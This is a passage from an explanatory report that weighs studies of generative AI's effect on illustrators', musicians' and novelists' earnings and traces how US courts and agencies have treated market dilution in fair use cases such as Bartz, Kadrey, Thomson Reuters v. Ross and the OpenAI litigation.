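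Illustrators in the most exposed areas also adapted. They used fewer of the tags popular with AI users and drew characters from more franchises.

The study is strong evidence that the arrival of AI changed what illustrators did, but weaker evidence about their livelihoods. Only 2.3% of the established illustrators counted as commercial, so the 10.1% figure mostly describes hobbyists. The data end six months after the launch and leave out earnings elsewhere. AI may also have hurt comic artists a little, in which case the comparison understates the harm to illustrators.

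*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 verified professional artists. They reported overwhelmingly negative effects at work, including fewer job opportunities and more stress. Artists know how much work they are getting, which website data can't show. But the survey has no comparison group unaffected by AI, and most participants strongly opposed using the technology, which may have influenced how they explained any shortage of work.

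### Music

A measured loss of income for musicians, which campaigners often need, is harder to find. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy's *The Canary in the Coal Mine* says AI music could put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or €4 billion a year. That would imply total revenue of nearly €17 billion without the loss. The loss is a forecast, and the brief gives no source or method for it.

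*Dream machine* (2026) cites figures from the streaming service Deezer showing that by April 2026 AI tracks made up 44% of new uploads, or about 75,000 tracks a day. An upload reduces a songwriter's share of the royalty pool only when a person, or a bot posing as one, plays it.

*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (ProMarket, 2026) reports the finding in its title, so listeners may not resist AI music for long if nobody tells them what they're hearing. But a preference in an experiment doesn't show that musicians lost sales, since someone who likes an AI track may keep playing the same human musicians as before.

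### Novels on Amazon

Publishing has better sales data. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues randomly selected 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each through AI-detection software and matched each book to its daily Amazon sales.

Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of the revenue in their launch period. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Many sold little, but one made $643,000 before Amazon took its share.

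The authors argue that the flood of new books diluted the market. They report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only about 9-fold. Both multiples are inflated because the sample contains only books published since January 2023 and so starts almost empty. Revenue per new book up to 90 days after release is a fairer measure. For books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It rose 35% in the group covering fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common.

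We would expect this result if AI books were taking readers from other novelists. It also fits a general glut, since people can self-publish more novels without AI, and earnings had risen in 2024 before they fell. The study is observational, and a detector can miss a writer who used AI for plotting but wrote every sentence themselves.

### Changed jobs or lost jobs

The effects look milder across whole occupations. Makridis (2026), writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, compared artistic occupations where language models could help with many tasks to those where they could help with few. Makridis used payroll records and household surveys and found no clear collapse in earnings soon after late 2022. Some estimates suggested weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations, but others didn't. Hours changed more clearly than pay, which might mean people were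 doing more drafts and coordination for the same money. Artists mainly used AI for ideas, drafts and basic tasks, and Makridis concluded that AI was rearranging tasks more than immediately replacing people.

This is compatible with the studies of Pixiv and the stock-image site. AI may take over one of an art director's many tasks, whereas a stock photographer sells finished pictures to buyers who can choose AI pictures instead. Makridis also measured exposure to language models, which is a poor guide to how image generators affect illustrators. And average pay can hold steady if people who can no longer find work drop out of the average.

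Evidence from Upwork also suggests that AI's effect depends on the type of work. Upwork acknowledged in *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) that AI was replacing low-value writing and translation, and some photography, but reported yearly growth of over 5% in several other fields, including graphic and presentation design. In 2026 Upwork said that new contracts for generative AI and creative production had risen 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell.

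In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared 63 types of Upwork job with what people asked ChatGPT to do. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall, while video and animation postings grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace. In 43 of the 63 types, heavier ChatGPT use coincided with a shrinking share of postings, or lighter use with a growing share. The other 20 showed the reverse, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple pattern of substitution.

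Employees of OpenAI and Upwork wrote the study, and both companies have an interest in showing that workers are adapting to AI. Its figures still support writers' complaints about lost commissions. They also show a weakness in measuring shares, since a type of work can gain share in a shrinking market without gaining any jobs. New contracts for video editors also don't replace any income copywriters lose.

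### Telling the effect of AI from the effect of training

Hardly any of this research tests whether training on particular works caused the harm. Kim and colleagues used comic artists as a benchmark because NovelAI was bad at comics, and Goldberg and Lam used brand pictures because the site banned AI versions of them. Developers may well have trained on work from both sides of each comparison. Comparing the two sides shows the effect of competition from AI, but not how much of that competition depended on training on anyone's pictures.

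The study shows AI images replacing human-made images on one website, but it doesn't identify which images trained the generators. Goldberg blurred this distinction when he told Waikar that AI outputs appear to be "substitutes for the human-created inputs".

A direct test would need two versions of the same generator, one trained with a group of illustrators' work and one without it. Researchers would give each version to a similar set of buyers, leave a third set with no generator, and track the illustrators' sales to each set. If sales fell by 15% with the first version and 14% with the second, AI would have cost the illustrators 15% of their sales, but training on their work would account for only one percentage point of that loss.

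Leaving one person's drawings out of a model's training data would test that person's claim to have lost money through training, while leaving out every unlicensed picture would better test how the kind of general consent rule Turkewitz wants would affect artists' sales. Such tests are difficult for outsiders because, as Kim and colleagues note, developers keep most details of their training data confidential. Comparing illustrators whose work is in a training set with those whose work is not would be easier, but it would miss much of the harm, because a generator trained on one watercolourist's work can also compete with watercolourists whose work it never used.

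In the closest study of working creators, Peukert and colleagues (2024) found that photographers uploaded less when AI training used their pictures, according to Kim and colleagues. The photographers were reacting to the training itself, and a photographer may hold back work in protest without having lost a client. The finding therefore gives more support to Newton-Rex's warning that some people will stop publishing than to a claim about lost income.

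Experiments with fiction come closer to the two-version test. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), professionally trained writers and language models both imitated acclaimed authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the models worked only from instructions and examples, but preferred the models' writing after researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on those authors' books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar preference. The extra training on particular books made the models more competitive with human writers. But the original models may already have learned from some of the same books, and nobody in the experiment had to choose which novel to buy.

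Two other findings suggest that particular artists' work adds commercial value to AI output. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that including an artist's name in the prompt made people like the image more and willing to pay more for products featuring it. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases that appear in at most five existing books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Among successful books with substantial AI text, those with more of these phrases earned more. Neither result shows that the artist or the earlier novelist lost a sale.

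Translators supplied training data long before ChatGPT. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) describes how their decisions became material for machine learning through translation memories, which are databases that pair original sentences with their translations. This makes a good case that translators as a group helped build the systems that now compete with them, but it doesn't show that any one translator's sentences were decisive.

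*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents an economic model in which paying creators from sales of AI content can shift demand further towards AI. Creators then sell less of their own work but can end up better off because they also earn money as suppliers of data, while consumers end up worse off. The extra displacement can disappear if getting a good result from the AI takes enough effort.

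## Market harm in US courts and government, 2023 to 2026

US copyright law gives an illustrator no right to keep her customers. If they leave her for AI pictures that resemble nothing she drew, she can sue over the copies of her work that the developer made for training, but not over the pictures themselves. The developer will usually answer that the copying was fair use, and the judge must then consider the fourth factor, the effect of the copying on the market for her work. She can cite her lost customers there as a reason to reject the defence.

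### Three losses for one illustrator

Suppose she earns $30,000 a year by licensing animal pictures to publishers at $300 each, and a developer trains an image generator on 200 of her pictures without asking. Over the next year she might lose money in three ways:

- **An unpaid licence fee.** She would have charged the developer $5 a picture, so she is missing $1,000.
- **A sale lost to a near copy.** A card company asks the generator for a fox, gets a picture almost identical to her best-known one and prints it. She loses $300.
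- **Sales lost to new pictures.** Twenty publishers who would each have bought one of her pictures use the generator to make animals that copy none of hers. She loses $6,000.

Judges readily count it as market harm when a card company uses a near copy of an artist's drawing, because the company got the drawing without paying her. A lost licence fee for training is harder to count. She can charge that fee only if the developer needed her permission, which is what the fair use ruling is supposed to decide. If a missing fee were always enough to show harm, every unlicensed use would look harmful.

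Under the theory of market dilution, the $6,000 counts too. That amount is more than four-fifths of her loss in this example, and it is the part lawyers dispute most.

### Warhol and the Copyright Office

The Supreme Court's last major fair use ruling before the AI cases was *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let Andy Warhol base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol then made a whole series from it. In 2016 his foundation licensed another picture from the series for a magazine cover, for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. The court held that the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, favoured Goldsmith, because her photograph and the licensed picture both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince.

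The court did not rule on market harm, but both sides in the AI cases rely on the decision. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that the decision seriously weakens the fair use rulings AI companies cite. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) cites the court's requirement that judges analyse the specific use a copyright owner complains about. It argues that a judge should therefore assess training separately from anything people later make with the model.

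The U.S. Copyright Office began its own study a few months after *Warhol*, asking the public about training, disclosure of training data, the legal status of AI output, and output that mimics human artists (*Copyright Office Issues Notice of Inquiry on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In May 2025, the office released a pre-publication version of its report on training. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the report found that some training may be fair use and some may not.

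The report also endorsed market dilution. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* illustrates the theory with a hypothetical about Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels. A developer trains a model on one of her novels and millions of other works, and someone else later uses the model to produce romance novels. Under the office's approach, any damage to Quinn's sales could count against the developer. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, calls the theory new and untested.

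Judges don't have to follow the report, and the administration has since disowned its reasoning. The Justice Department told the court in New York that the views of Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office when it released the report, deserve no deference. Perlmutter was challenging her removal from the post when the department made that argument.

### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025, two federal judges in the same California district ruled two days apart on whether developers could train language models on books without permission. Both allowed it on the facts before them, but they disagreed about competition.

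Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the company behind the Claude models. He called training the models on their books "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from their original one. He thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they draw on a book they once read. The authors complained that Claude would produce a mass of competing books. Alsup answered that one could say the same about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

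Anthropic still lost part of the case, because Alsup held that fair use did not cover its downloading of millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria considered all three kinds of loss. He rejected the claim about near copies because Meta's model could not reproduce enough of the authors' text to matter, and the claim about licence fees because authors have no automatic right to a market for training data. But he took market dilution seriously, reasoning that a model that can produce endless books could weaken people's incentive to write even if none of its output resembles an existing book. He found Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren unconvincing because no child can produce books on that scale. He thought developers would generally have to pay for the works they train on.

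Meta still won, because the plaintiffs had hardly mentioned dilution and offered no useful evidence of it. Winters and Mechling (2025), two lawyers who analysed the ruling, note that any "meaningful evidence" of dilution would have kept the case alive. Chhabria's remarks about dilution therefore did not decide the result, and other judges are free to ignore them. He acknowledged that the theory had "never made a difference in a case before".

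### What the Bartz settlement paid for

Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement won approval in July 2026, and describes the sum as a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material.

That description is misleading because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the authors' remaining claim was about the pirated library. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, also traces the settlement to his ruling on pirated books. When the parties announced the deal in September 2025, it came to roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books.

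The payment does not depend on displacement. A novelist whose sales collapsed after ChatGPT appeared has the same claim as one whose sales doubled, as long as Anthropic downloaded pirated copies of both their books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a second-hand copy and scans it would owe nothing, even though its model would compete with the author just as strongly.

### A competitor that copied no text into its product

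Copyright owners did better in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the case produced the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to build a rival search tool, hired a contractor to write about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, and Ross trained its software on the questions and answers. The software responded to customers' questions with passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and never showed them the headnotes.

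Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025, finding that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. On the fourth factor, he counted harm to the market for legal research and to a possible market for AI training data. Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes Bibas as saying that the effect on that possible market was "enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data itself. Chhabria rejected this kind of loss four months later.

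The appeals court upheld the result on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that Ross had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross's advertisements compared its service with Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

Ross's customers received nothing that Thomson Reuters had written, so those lost sales look more like the illustrator's missing $6,000 than like the harm from the card company's near copy. The similarity helps creators, but only to a point, because Ross took one company's material to build a substitute for that company's main product, while a chatbot trained on millions of books can also write a cover letter or fix a spreadsheet. The judges also stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI.

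Commentators interpret the ruling according to which side they support. Many rights holders share the view in the title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule for ideas that can be expressed in only one way.

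Proof of harm mattered in an earlier case in April 2026, when the same appeals court sided with UpCodes, a website that republished building standards word for word. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the standards body had failed to prove that the site was taking over its market.

### The OpenAI litigation

The largest test of market dilution is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. His court has combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the *New York Times*, other publishers, and authors including George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. The *Times* argues that the companies' products substitute for its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI denies that the case sets human authorship against AI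 and accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday".

The Justice Department sided with OpenAI on September 1, 2026. Its lawyers argued that training reveals nothing to the public and so cannot replace anyone's article or book. If a user later gets a near copy out of the model, they said, a court can deal with that copy separately. They also argued that output that copies no protected expression does not cause the kind of harm the fourth factor covers, even if it takes readers away.

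Their best example is Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. Under Chhabria's logic, they said, Didion would have owed Hemingway money for every piece she published, since her writing competed with other authors' work. This is unfair to Chhabria, whose concern was scale. A judge who accepts the market dilution theory could easily find that one new writer did no measurable damage to Hemingway's sales.

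The department is also inconsistent about output. Its lawyers say that harm from future output is irrelevant to whether training is fair, but they count the stories, songs and film scripts that people will make with the trained models as a benefit of training. One of their examples is a writer with little money who uses AI to illustrate an article, "which otherwise might require a photographer or license". If a court counts the writer's gain, it is hard to see why it should ignore the photographer's lost commission.

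Like Microsoft, the lawyers argue that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, and they add that the fees would mostly benefit established media companies. They take no position on whether licensing on that scale is feasible.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposes the market dilution theory. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* quotes its warning that publishers would gain a veto over any work that might compete with theirs, and control over genres and styles. In their post for the foundation, Noble and McSherry recall earlier panics, such as the composer John Philip Sousa's 1906 prediction that the gramophone and player piano would destroy composition, and the film studios' fight against the video recorder in the 1980s.

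Those examples are a reason to distrust predictions of disaster, but they don't show whether AI is hurting creators now. The foundation calls the flood of AI works "imagined", which is hard to reconcile with the studies of Pixiv and self-published novels.

By November 2026, outsiders had filed 56 amicus briefs in the OpenAI copyright litigation, 29 for the copyright owners, 19 for the AI companies and eight for neither side. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that at least 44 discussed market dilution. Only the market for licences drew more comment. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the market dilution theory.

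In its brief of October 29, the Copyright Alliance also emphasizes licences, saying that "robust" licensing markets for AI training already exist. It cites Amazon's deal with the *New York Times* and Universal's and Warner's agreements with Stability AI. Such deals weaken the complaint that counting lost licence fees as market harm is circular, because an owner can point to prices that developers have paid.

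Sag (2026) disputes this in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He argues that a developer may pay for access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, and that neither kind of deal proves a wider market for permission to train. That seems right for a newspaper's paywalled archive, but less persuasive for a picture that anyone can download, where the developer gets little from the owner except permission.

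Even if the Copyright Alliance is right, a ruling based on licence fees would get the illustrator $1,000, and her twenty former clients could keep using the generator.

### The case for and against counting dilution

The wording of the fourth factor, "the effect of the use upon the potential market for or value of" her work, helps the illustrator because it does not require the effect to come through a copy. Her complaint is that the developer copied 200 of her drawings, and she wants the court to consider the results before excusing the copying. She does not claim to own the generator's pictures of animals, so saying that they infringe nothing does not fully answer her complaint.

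Copyright's purpose can also support her, because Congress gives authors exclusive rights so that people will create new work. If copying those works produces a machine that makes it hard to earn a living from illustration, fewer people may become illustrators. Creative-industry unions told Stein's court that an early OpenAI employee had foreseen something similar for genre novelists, who would increasingly worry "about us substituting for them on Amazon".

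Opponents reply that copyright law has never treated every lost sale as a harm. A savage parody can ruin a song's sales, but the Supreme Court said in 1994 that this damage doesn't count, because the parody doesn't replace the song. The writer of a new detective novel owes nothing for drawing readers away from an older one. Authors Alliance calls market dilution "ordinary competition" and doubts that courts could confine it to AI, since "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it."

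The most difficult objection is that copying the illustrator's 200 pictures may not have cost her the $6,000. If the generator would have worked just as well without them, the twenty publishers would still have left her. Sag makes a related point when he calls individual rights a poor fit for speculative collective harms.

Rights holders can respond with another established fair use question, namely what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. A judge can then consider the copying of all illustrators' work together, and should compare the generator with one trained on no unlicensed pictures. If the generator without those pictures would have been much worse, illustrators lost clients because of the unlicensed copying. The Justice Department accepts that the question can be relevant but says the competing output must still resemble the original.

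This answer is a problem for campaigners if licensed models will be just as capable, as Newton-Rex says they will. Lawyers for the AI companies can then argue that creators would have lost the same clients to a licensed model.

The studies of Pixiv and the stock-image site give future plaintiffs much better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had. But the studies measure the effect of AI in general, and a careful judge would also want evidence on the effect of unlicensed training.

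Turkewitz's objections to AI in October 2025 concerned consent rather than market dilution. But under the narrower version of fair use he described in 2018, serious market harm alone would defeat the defence. Chhabria treated market harm as the most important factor but still weighed it against the others.

### Workers who own no copyright

Many of the people whose jobs are at risk could not bring any of these claims. Under US law, an employer normally owns what its staff create as part of their jobs. Freelancers often sign their rights away. The Copyright Act also lists translations among the commissioned works that a client can own from the start if both sides agree in writing.

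In the Ross case, for example, Thomson Reuters' editors wrote the headnotes, but the company owns them and will receive any damages, and the ruling gives the editors no share.

A stronger licensing market could even hurt translators. An agency that owns a large translation memory could sell a developer permission to train on it, and the translators who wrote the sentences would then compete with a better machine without having been asked. The American Federation of Musicians is trying to prevent something similar in its talks with the record labels. The Trichordist reports that those talks were due to resume on November 3, 2026.

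These workers could still gain indirectly if courts made training more expensive, because AI tools might then improve more slowly or cost more, and some employers would keep their staff for longer. But that benefit depends on what the copyright owner does. If the illustrator had drawn her animals as an employee of a greeting card company, the company could collect the licence fee, buy a subscription to the generator and lay her off.
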